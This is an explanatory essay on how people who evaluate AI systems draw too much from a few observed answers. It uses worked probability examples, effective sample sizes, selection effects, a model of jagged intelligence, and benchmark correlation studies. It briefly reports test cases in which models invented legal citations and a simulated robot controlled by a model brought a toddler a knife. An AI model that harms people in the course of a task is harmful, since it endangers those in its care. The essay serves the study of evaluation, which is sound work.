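# How evaluators overgeneralize AI competence from small samples of observed behaviour

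## What evaluators infer from a few AI answers

Anyone who uses, buys or tests an AI system sees only a small part of what it does and has to guess at the rest. A manager tries an assistant on a handful of documents before giving it to a whole department. A testing company runs a few hundred questions and then sums up in a sentence what the system can do. People often conclude more than their few observations support, sometimes in the system's favour and sometimes against it.

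A lawyer at a firm that is thinking of buying an AI assistant asks it ten questions on contract law, checks the answers and finds all ten right. She is an *evaluator*, which here means anyone who judges what an AI system can do, whether a user, a buyer, a professional tester or an auditor. Each question is an *item*, and contract law is the *task*, a kind of work that consists of many similar items. She wants to know about a *capability*, the system's ability to do the task in general, beyond the ten items she tried.

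She comes away impressed. She may now expect the assistant to get the next contract question right and to cope with tax law too, and she may have stopped worrying that it will cite a case that does not exist. The same ten answers prompted all three beliefs, but she would have to check each one differently.

The belief about the next contract question is a *within-task inference*, from a few items of a task to the success rate on that same task. Ten right answers are direct evidence for it, but how strong that evidence is depends on where she got the questions. If she took them from a student's revision guide, while the firm's clients ask about half-finished supply agreements under two legal systems, her questions and the next one share little except the label "contract law". She would do better to draw further questions from the firm's own files. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM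 Fallibility* (2026) makes the general point that an estimate of reliability is only as good as the inputs and reference answers used to produce it.

Her belief about tax law is an *across-task inference*, an inference from performance on one task to performance on another. Even a thousand more contract questions would add little evidence about the AI's performance on tax law. She needs to ask some tax questions, or to know whether AI systems that do well on contract law also tend to do well on tax law.

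The belief about citations is a *rare-failure inference*, which concludes that a failure does not occur because the sample did not contain it. Ten answers are too few to support this conclusion, since an assistant that invents a citation in one answer out of a hundred has about a 90% chance of inventing none in ten answers. An answer can also state the law correctly and support it with a fictitious case, so unless she looked up every case, she cannot rule out invented citations even in these ten answers.

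An example from *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* shows that different questions call for different numbers. GPT-4, now an old model, produced valid first plans for 40 of 100 problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, so its estimated reliability as a planner is 0.40. When the same model judges plans, the relevant numbers are how often it accepts a bad plan and how often it rejects a good one.

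To *overgeneralize* is to change one's belief about unobserved behaviour more than the observations warrant. The resulting belief may still be true. If the assistant turns out to be excellent at tax law, the lawyer who inferred this from its contract answers was lucky, and her method will mislead her some other time. Evaluators can also overgeneralize from failures. The lawyer would have made the same error if the assistant had botched her first question and she had then told the partners that AI was no use for legal work. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, describes a case that invites this error. Some months after the summer of 2025, the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. The answer is silly, but one trick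 question is weak evidence that the systems have no common sense.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish between what someone does on a test and what they are able to do, a distinction they usually trace to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the two terms in a way that applies to machines. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and *competence* is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can pass a test without competence, and a well-prepared student can panic and fail. A single success or failure therefore does not show whether a system has an ability, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the same rule to people who study AI in *Agentic Large Language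 Models*.

Most people readily accept that an AI system can pass a test without having the ability being tested, because they know the questions may have been in its training data. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers neglect the possibility that a system can also fail a test despite having the ability, and they collect cases in which something else caused the failure.

A researcher can test a language model's grammar by asking it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives the model a better score. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand, and a model can fail at it even when it tracks grammar well. In another case, people had outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback,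 while the models had received only the test. When a later researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

In the best-known example, earlier chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and many users took this as proof that the systems were stupid. But language models receive text in chunks called tokens, so the word may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the mistake to a limit of perception, since the model has no direct access to the individual letters, and concludes that the mistake doesn't support strong conclusions about the model's wider abilities.

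This line of argument is risky because a loyal enough defender can use it to explain away any failure. *Deflating Deflationism* sensibly requires that the excuse explain the failure better than the plain explanation that the ability is missing. That condition can be hard to meet. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. Language models matched average people on the ordinary version but did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. Those researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Their opponents replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed over whether the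 counting is part of the ability or only an obstacle to using it, and more puzzles of the same sort would not have resolved that.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the same model can fail a problem when it has little room for this and solve it when it has more. A failure under a tight limit is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability, though it is quite good evidence of what the lawyer's firm will get if it buys the cheap setting.

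### Jaggedness

Inferences from a few answers would go wrong less often if AI systems and people found the same things hard. AI abilities are uneven in an unfamiliar way, usually called *jaggedness*. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the term's history. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues posted a paper on an experiment with consultants that described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that look about as difficult. On 25 July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, announced "jagged intelligence" as his own phrase. His example was that leading models at the time wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Ethan Mollick, one of the nine authors, replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come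 across it.

The idea of jaggedness is older than the term. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, connect it with Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that machines can be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. Because people's abilities are uneven too, they count a model as jagged only insofar as its peaks and valleys differ from the typical human ones, and they propose an index to measure this. On their definition, a model that beat people by the same margin at everything would not be jagged at all, and neither would one that fell short by the same margin at everything. Jaggedness therefore concerns how poorly a person's sense of "easy" and "hard" predicts what a system can do, rather than how good the system is overall.

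The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described leading systems as jagged in February 2026, and listed counting objects in an image among the simple tasks they got wrong. The strongest models have improved considerably since then, but counting remains a weak point. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of elementary questions, described in *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One item shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 items come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of items correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they reached 100% even when scored by whole group. But when a group counted only if the model got its variants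 right every time, the five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

These models have the competence but do not always perform. An evaluator who tried one neon sign would very probably see a right answer and learn nothing about the occasional wrong one. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, and only if such a failure would look absurd. Because of this selection, the results show that the best models of late 2026 still make mistakes of this kind, but not how often an ordinary user's questions will produce one.

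In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick reports on several ambitious projects he gave to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, and writes that its jaggedness, or uneven ability, is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He checked the result himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors in work he thinks would have taken people months. Yet the first version was a joyless set of web pages with tests. When he asked the model to explain why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it produced confident readings that did not take into account what Auden had said about the poems. It fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but identified none of them unprompted. This does not really conflict with the DeepMind result, because a few large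 projects are a poor way to catch errors that occur in two to four answers out of a hundred.

Such examples go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Metz wrote that leading systems had failed to master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that an untrained person can solve. By August, a single new model had raised the record on that test from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) sensibly recommends retesting a reported failure on each new model before relying on it.

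### Why the habit works for people

If a job candidate had answered the lawyer's ten questions, the lawyer would again have expected decent answers on tax, this time with better reason. The candidate has been through law school, where the same students take both subjects, and anyone who learned one well probably has the patience and reading skill for the other. A candidate who doesn't know enough about tax will usually notice and say so. And someone who knows contract law doesn't make up a case by accident. The lawyer's conclusion depends mostly on these assumptions, which come from her long experience of other people rather than from the ten answers.

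That experience is a fair guide because human abilities tend to go together. Karpathy, whom Metz quotes, calls them "highly correlated" and says they improve together from birth to adulthood. The guide is rough, since a contract specialist may know little about inheritance tax, but it is good enough that schools and employers rely on it all the time. A bar exam, for example, judges candidates on a few hours of questions instead of years of practice. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that such exams rest on unstated assumptions about the candidate, for instance that the candidate has not memorized large portions of the internet. A language model may violate that assumption, and then a pass no longer predicts what it does for a person.

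Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggest that an AI system's abilities might be uneven because a model becomes good at what its training data and its developers' tests cover well, and stays unreliable at what they cover poorly. Written text records a great deal of what people produce but much less of the thinking behind it, such as checking whether their work makes sense. They asked leading models of late 2025 for a small web application for practising chess positions with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code, with a proper board and draggable pieces, but included impossible positions, such as one with White to play and Black already in check. Mineault and colleagues remark that a novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces but would at least have checked that the app could be used for practising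 endgames. They expected later models to fix this fault, but they claim more broadly that human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from one task to the next are "dramatically off the mark".

The Yale Review essay goes further and says that in AI, unlike in people, one skill does not predict similar skills. That claim is about correlations across many tasks and systems, and no number of striking failures can establish it, because people select those failures for being striking. The chess application shows that one system, on one occasion, wrote good code without a sound grasp of the purpose. To find out how often this happens, someone has to test many systems on many tasks and compare the scores.

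## How much a few observations can show

Probability theory can be used to calculate how much the lawyer's ten right answers should change each of her three beliefs, which gives a standard for judging whether she overgeneralizes.

### The next question on the same task

Suppose that before she asked anything, the lawyer thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Each right answer makes the high rates more credible and the low ones less so. After s right answers to n questions, her best estimate of the success rate is

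(s + 1)/(n + 2)

and this is also the probability she should give to a right answer on the next question. Ten out of ten gives 11/12, or about 92%. She can be 95% sure that the rate is above 76%. But the chance that the next ten answers will all be right as well is only 11/21, or 52%, which is probably lower than most people would guess after a perfect run.

The same formula applies to failures. If the assistant gets her first question wrong and she asks no more, her estimate should drop from 1/2 to 1/3. That is a real drop, but far too small to support the conclusion that the assistant is "no use for legal work".

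The uniform prior is only one possible starting point, and it is rather pessimistic for a product sold by a serious company. A more general version lets her start as if she had already seen a right answers and b wrong ones, and her estimate becomes (a + s)/(a + b + n). This is called beta-binomial updating, after the beta distribution that describes her beliefs about the rate and the binomial distribution that describes the count of successes. Suppose she knows that rival assistants get about 90% of such questions right, and she gives this as much weight as 20 answers. Ten right answers then raise her estimate from 90% to 93%. A sceptical colleague who expected 50%, with the same weight, should go up to 67%. The two still disagree, and neither has made a mistake. To judge whether someone has overgeneralized, an observer therefore needs to know their starting belief as well as their final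 one.

An evaluator can assess the evidence separately from the prior. The *signal strength* of an observation is how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another. If a strong assistant gets 90% of contract questions right and a weak one gets 30%, a right answer favours "strong" by 3 to 1. When answers are independent, these ratios multiply, so ten right answers favour "strong" by about 59,000 to 1. If the two assistants instead get 99% and 90% right, the same ten answers favour the better one by only 2.6 to 1. Ten right answers therefore nearly rule out a bad assistant but do little to distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

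When an evaluator is judging whether an assistant answers correctly 90% of the time or 30% of the time, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one. The weak assistant gives wrong answers 70% of the time and the strong one 10%, so a single error favours "weak" by 7 to 1, while a single right answer favours "strong" by only 3 to 1. An evaluator who reacts more to a failure than to a success may therefore be reasoning well, depending on which hypotheses she is choosing between.

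### Failures that did not turn up

Now suppose the lawyer has looked up every case that the assistant cited and found them all genuine. If it invents a citation in a share f of its answers, the probability of n clean answers in a row is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the evidence reasonably well, she sets this probability to 5% and solves for f:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten answers this comes to 26%. If the true rate were any higher, ten answers in a row without an error would happen less than one time in twenty. So the lawyer has stopped worrying about invented cases on evidence that is compatible with the system inventing them in one of every four answers.

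When f is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. For ten answers this gives 30%, which is a bit high, but for a hundred it gives 3%, close to the exact 2.95%. To get the bound below 1%, she would need 299 clean answers, with every citation checked. To get it below 0.1%, she would need nearly 3,000.

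Prior knowledge doesn't help much here. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant never invents citations and that it does so in one answer out of a hundred. Ten clean answers should raise her confidence in "never" only from 50% to 52.5%, because they are almost as likely if the assistant occasionally invents citations as if it never does.

All of this assumes that future answers come from the same source as the ones she tested, and no number of clean answers can establish that. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100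 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 30% is not a real-world rate. Still, a tester with a hundred clean written answers could have put the failure rate below 3%, and that estimate would have been right only for written answers.

### From ten tasks to an eleventh

Evaluators often want to say how good a system is at some broad kind of work, so they test several tasks with several items each. Treating all the items as one big sample overstates the evidence, because results on items from the same task tend to be similar. If a robot has failed to load the washing machine five times, a sixth failure is predictable and adds little to what the evaluator knows about how well the robot does housework in general.

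The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures how alike the outcomes of items from the same task are. It is 0 if they have no more in common than items from different tasks, and 1 if every item of a task turns out the same way. With N items in all and m items per task, the *effective sample size* is

N/(1 + (m − 1)r)

which is the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the related ones actually made.

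The formula follows from splitting the uncertainty in an average score into two parts, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) do in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* for AI agents, which use tools to carry out jobs in several steps. The first part is the luck of individual attempts, which shrinks as attempts accumulate, and the second is the real difference in success rates between tasks, which shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. If the average success rate is μ, the luck in a single attempt contributes a variance of μ(1 − μ)(1 − r) on average and the difference between tasks contributes μ(1 − μ)r. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also uses this split. Averaging the luck over all N items and the task differences over the N/m tasks gives a total variance of μ(1 − μ)(1 + (m − 1)r)/N. This is the variance of a simple random sample with N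 replaced by the effective sample size.

A recent robotics test shows how much this can matter. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten scored episodes, each with a new room, lighting and layout. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. (Its headline score of 71.0 is higher because it includes partial credit.)

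If the 100 episodes were independent, the standard error of that 61% would be about 5 percentage points, and the 95% range would run from 51% to 71%. But there are ten episodes per task, and episodes of the same task may be correlated. If that correlation, r, is 0.5, the effective sample size is 100/5.5, or about 18. The standard error then rises to about 11 points, and the range widens to between 39% and 83%.

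| Intraclass correlation | Effective size of the 100 episodes | Standard error | Largest effective size with ten tasks, however many episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.9 points | no limit |
| 0.1 | 53 | 6.7 points | 100 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 9.8 points | 30 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 11.4 points | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 15.4 points | 10 |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but the published results make it reasonable. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all thirty episodes with the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In the other six tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 31 of 60 episodes. The standard estimate of r from these results is at least about 1/3, the value it would have if those 31 successes were spread as evenly as possible across the six tasks. The estimate is rough because there are only ten tasks, but a standard error of about 10 points is still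 closer to the truth than one of 5.

The last column of the table is perhaps the most useful for anyone planning a test. At an r of 0.5, Artificial Analysis could have run a million episodes of the same ten tasks without raising the effective sample size above 20. A hundred episodes spread over fifty tasks, two per task, would have had an effective sample size of 67.

Which range is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who only wants to predict how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on a second round of the same ten tasks can be much more confident, with a standard error of at most 4 points. The 11-point figure applies to household and industrial work in general, and only if the ten tasks are roughly a random sample of it. Artificial Analysis instead chose them to cover four groups of skills. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative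 mix of tasks.

Similarly, if the lawyer asks the assistant the same contract question twenty times, she learns how consistently it answers that question, but she has still tried only one.

### How one task can inform another

Success on one task can still be relevant to the next, and a *hierarchical model* is the standard way to work out how relevant. It gives each task its own success rate, treats those rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. If the tasks tested so far have similar rates, the model predicts that a new one will probably have a similar rate too. If the rates vary widely, the estimate for a new task depends mostly on whatever direct evidence there is about that task.

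The simplest such model combines a beta distribution of success rates with binomial counts. In this model, the average of the other tasks counts for as much as (1 − r)/r direct observations. Suppose the lawyer knows that the assistant gets 90% of questions right across many areas of law. She then asks it two tax questions, and it gets both wrong. If r is 0.01, so that its success rate hardly differs between areas of law, the average counts for 99 observations and her estimate for tax law should drop only to 88%. If r is 0.1, the average counts for nine observations and the estimate should drop to 74%. If r is 0.5, it counts for one, and the estimate should drop to 30%.

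With an r of 0.5, the best guess for the robot on an eleventh household task is still 61%, but with a standard deviation of 34 points. Under the model, the robot is likely to be either mostly able or mostly unable to do such a task, which is roughly the pattern in the first ten.

So the across-task inference depends heavily on r, and an evaluator who has tested only one task has no data on r. The lawyer who generalizes from contract law to tax law is implicitly using a value of r drawn from her experience of people. Unless she replaces it with measured correlations between AI abilities, she may infer too much about the AI's tax work from its successes or failures in contract law.

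A hierarchical model can also hide a lack of data, because it always produces an estimate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns about this in its analysis of nine pooled benchmarks, where shared models and scaffolds (the software that runs a model as an agent) link the benchmarks. If two parts of the data have no such link, the hierarchical assumptions may still yield a comparison between them, but the observations do not support it.

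With enough data, researchers can check whether pooling is justified. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had the internet on five tasks. The analysts fitted some models that treated the tasks as unrelated and others that used results from each task to inform the estimates for the rest. They kept one of the pooled models because it better predicted observations left out of the fit. Other papers use pooling to score AI systems. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses it to make estimates more stable for tasks with few items, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses it to evaluate a single system on a small budget.

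### Examples that someone chose

So far the lawyer has drawn her own questions, but evaluators often see examples that someone else picked, such as those in a sales demonstration or a widely shared post. Treating these examples as a random sample is called *selection neglect*, and it can lead to very large errors.

Suppose the lawyer thinks a vendor is equally likely to be selling the strong assistant, with its 90% success rate, or the weak one, with 30%. One success on a randomly drawn question should make her 75% confident that it is the strong one. Now suppose the vendor made 20 independent attempts and showed her only the best. The strong assistant is practically certain to succeed at least once, and the weak one fails all 20 times with probability 0.7^20, which is less than one in a thousand. She is therefore only about 1.0008 times as likely to see a success from the strong assistant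 as from the weak one, instead of 3 times as likely, and her confidence should stay almost exactly at 50%.

The evaluator will rarely know how many attempts the vendor made, but even a suspicion that the vendor picked the best one should make the demonstration much weaker evidence. If she thinks the vendor was equally likely to show a random attempt or the best of 20, the success she saw is only about 1.5 times as likely from a strong assistant as from a weak one. She can recover the lost evidence by asking for all 20 results, since a strong assistant would have succeeded about 18 times and a weak one about six.

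A chosen success still shows that the system can do the task at least sometimes, which is useful when the alternative is that it can't do it at all. An assistant with a 1% success rate has only an 18% chance of producing a success in 20 attempts, so a success picked from 20 attempts favours the strong assistant over this one by 5.5 to 1. A picked example can therefore be decent evidence that the competence exists, while being nearly worthless as evidence of how reliably the system performs.

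Failures chosen from many attempts are also weak evidence. An error on a random attempt favours the weak assistant by 7 to 1, but an error picked from 20 attempts favours it by only 1.14 to 1, because the strong assistant also makes at least one error in 20 attempts 88% of the time. A popular system makes far more than 20 attempts. If a million people each ask one question and the system gives an absurd answer once in ten thousand times, there will be about a hundred absurd answers to post. A reader who sees five of them learns almost nothing about how often the system gives such answers.

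### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) asks what happens to users who reason correctly but can't see where an AI system is weak. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer to each is a number. The answers change along the line like a random walk (formally, a Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may have very different answers. The AI has the correct answer at points scattered randomly along the line. Everywhere else, it makes the best possible guess by interpolating between the nearest of these points on either side.

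The expected squared error is therefore zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. In a gap of length X, it is X/4 at the middle and averages X/6 across the gap. Longer gaps have larger errors, and jaggedness in this model is the unevenness of the gap lengths.

Users benefit from an answer if its expected error is within some tolerance, which is lower when mistakes are harmful or hard to check. They may know the system's overall benchmark scores and have heard anecdotes about it, but they don't know where its gaps are, so they can't tell whether a task is close to a known point or far from any. Gans calls them blind users, and they have to decide whether to rely on the system for everything or for nothing.

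Gans explains the main result with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. If anything above 6 metres is unsafe, the bridge is safe by the engineer's average but unsafe by the walker's. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is larger in Gans's model, where the known points are scattered randomly and a user's expected error is exactly twice the error calculated from the average gap. Doubling the density of known points halves every error but doesn't change that factor of two, which only more even spacing would reduce.

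The factor of two comes from comparing two ways of weighting. The engineer counts each gap once, like a benchmark that gives every subject the same weight, while the user meets gaps in proportion to the number of tasks they contain. Weighting matters even without Brownian motion. Milletarì and Kundu give a simpler example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. Its overall success rate is 35% if the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, compared with 65% if it makes up one quarter. An evaluator who samples at random from the work that users actually bring gets the right weights automatically, so the paradox disappears. Gans recommends roughly this, or reweighting the benchmark scores to match real use.

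The direction of the effect also depends on the assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, which seems doubtful for real systems. People may well ask most about the things that are best covered in the training data. If the walker spent 80% of the time on the short spans, the average span underfoot would be 3.2 metres, which is shorter than the engineer's figure. Gans's basic model also keeps the density of known points the same everywhere. He mentions as an extension that the density could vary, which would create regions that stay hard even as the system improves. The model is also simplified to a single dimension. Gans shows that the overexposure to large gaps carries over to more dimensions, but the exact factor may not.

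The paper models users who make no errors of judgment and contains no data on real ones. This makes it a useful benchmark for separating disappointment caused by missing information from disappointment caused by bad reasoning. It also shows how users can remain too pessimistic after a system improves. Suppose they learn where the system is reliable by trying it, draw conclusions only about similar tasks, and try it only where they already trust it. Then they will never discover an improvement in an area they have written off if that area is far from anything they still use the system for. A lawyer who gave up on AI for tax work after an early failure could happily use it for contracts through several new versions without ever getting a reason to reconsider it for tax.

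## How far success on one task predicts success on another

To judge how well an AI system handles tax law from how well it handles contract law, the lawyer needs to know how closely its abilities on different tasks correlate. Researchers have studied this mostly by comparing many models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with a scoring rule. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so refusing to generalize at all would also be a mistake.

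### Scores that rise and fall together

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the humanoid robot test, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Zhu used twelve benchmarks. Eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and finding information in long documents, and four imitate paid professional work or jobs that require several steps with tools. The leaderboard had scores on all twelve for 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

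A correlation of 0.79 is strong. Suppose scores on contract law and tax law were also correlated at 0.79, and the lawyer's assistant scored two standard deviations above the average model on a long contract-law benchmark. The lawyer's best guess for its tax-law score should then be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, give or take 0.6.

Researchers often summarize such correlations with principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In tests of people, this sum typically captures 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Psychologists treat it as a measure of general intelligence, or g. For AI models the share is usually higher. It was 79% in Zhu's data, almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and 90% in Krakauer's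 analysis of 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The lowest figure, about half, comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That analysis used more varied data with many gaps, which Epoch AI filled with estimates.

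Researchers agree less about how many further dimensions the scores contain. A common rule is to keep only the components that are larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Zhu kept one by this rule, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* kept three. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five on an older leaderboard of open models. However, a single factor fitted to the same leaderboard accounted for 72% of the variance that the benchmarks shared.

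Epoch AI relies on the common factor for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which gives each model a single number. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses them so that the expected score

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually got. A model's index therefore yields a predicted score even on a benchmark that nobody has run it on. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It also publishes indices for single domains. A model might have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, meaning that it does mathematics like a generally stronger model.

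Zhu tested such predictions by hiding each of the four professional-work benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. This figure probably overstates a bit how well the method would predict performance on new kinds of work, because the eleven always included the other three professional-work benchmarks.

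### How much of this is just newer models being better

A model from 2023 is worse than a model from 2026 at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that spans several years, even if models of the same age have different strengths. Epoch AI warns about this effect and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its collection.

The lawyer is choosing between assistants on sale today, so she needs the correlation among models of about the same age. Zhu estimated it by removing the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts. The main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points. When Krakauer made a similar correction, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A large common factor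 therefore remains, but the lawyer should trust it somewhat less than the raw correlations suggest.

The reason scores on different benchmarks correlate matters for tasks that no benchmark covers. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at about the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a lawyer who specialises in, say, the pension rules of a small country would get very different results. Her AI assistant's success with contracts is good evidence about its ability with pensions in the deep world, but in the contingent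 world this is true only if the developer also worked on pensions.

Epoch AI's data hint at the contingent world, in which models do well across many tasks because developers train for all of them. The second-largest component in the data, after the general one, was high for models that did well on agentic tasks and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence. A benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for would be a better test, but outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training.

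### What the common factor leaves out

If three assistants scored 50%, 70% and 90% on contract law and 10%, 30% and 50% on tax law, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be perfect, and one component would capture all of the variance. But a lawyer who saw the best assistant score 90% on contract law and expected about the same on tax law would be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

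The lawyer could use the correlation to identify which assistant would be best at tax law, but not to judge how hard tax law is for AI systems in general, because the calculation first subtracts each benchmark's average. If every model had the same strange gap in its abilities, factor analysis would not show it. The high shares of variance are therefore compatible with very jagged abilities. To avoid the 40-point error, she needs to know current systems' average score on tax law.

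Gaps specific to one model can be large too. *DEPART* (2026) found that overall differences between models accounted for 67% of the variance in scores on multilingual benchmarks of language understanding. In its other group of multilingual benchmarks, a model's overall level was a poor guide to its score on any one benchmark. That level typically differed from the average by about 6 percentage points, but the model's score on a particular benchmark typically differed from what its level would predict by about 12.

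Even a correct score for a whole benchmark does not show which items the model will get wrong. If a lawyer uses an AI assistant that gets 90% of tax questions right, she knows which answers to check if its errors are on the questions a trainee would find hardest, but she has to check every answer if the errors could be on any question.

### Human time as a guide to AI difficulty

The largest body of evidence on whether AI systems struggle with the same items as people comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its 228 items (METR calls them tasks) are self-contained assignments, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to do the items, timed them, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of items without usable times, it used an expert's estimate or something similar.

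METR then gave each item to AI agents, usually six times, and fitted a curve for each model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the time a person needs to complete it. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β. The model's *time horizon* is the value of t at which p is 50%, which for GPT-4 was about four minutes. It refers to how long the work takes a person, not how long the AI can run.

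The time a task takes humans predicts AI success over the full range, from seconds to many hours. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results for 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between human time and AI difficulty, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An evaluator who sees a system handle three-minute tasks of this kind can expect it to do nearly as well on twenty-minute ones, which are about seven times as long. The same inference from half-hour tasks to tasks seven times as long, which take over three hours, would be much less reliable.

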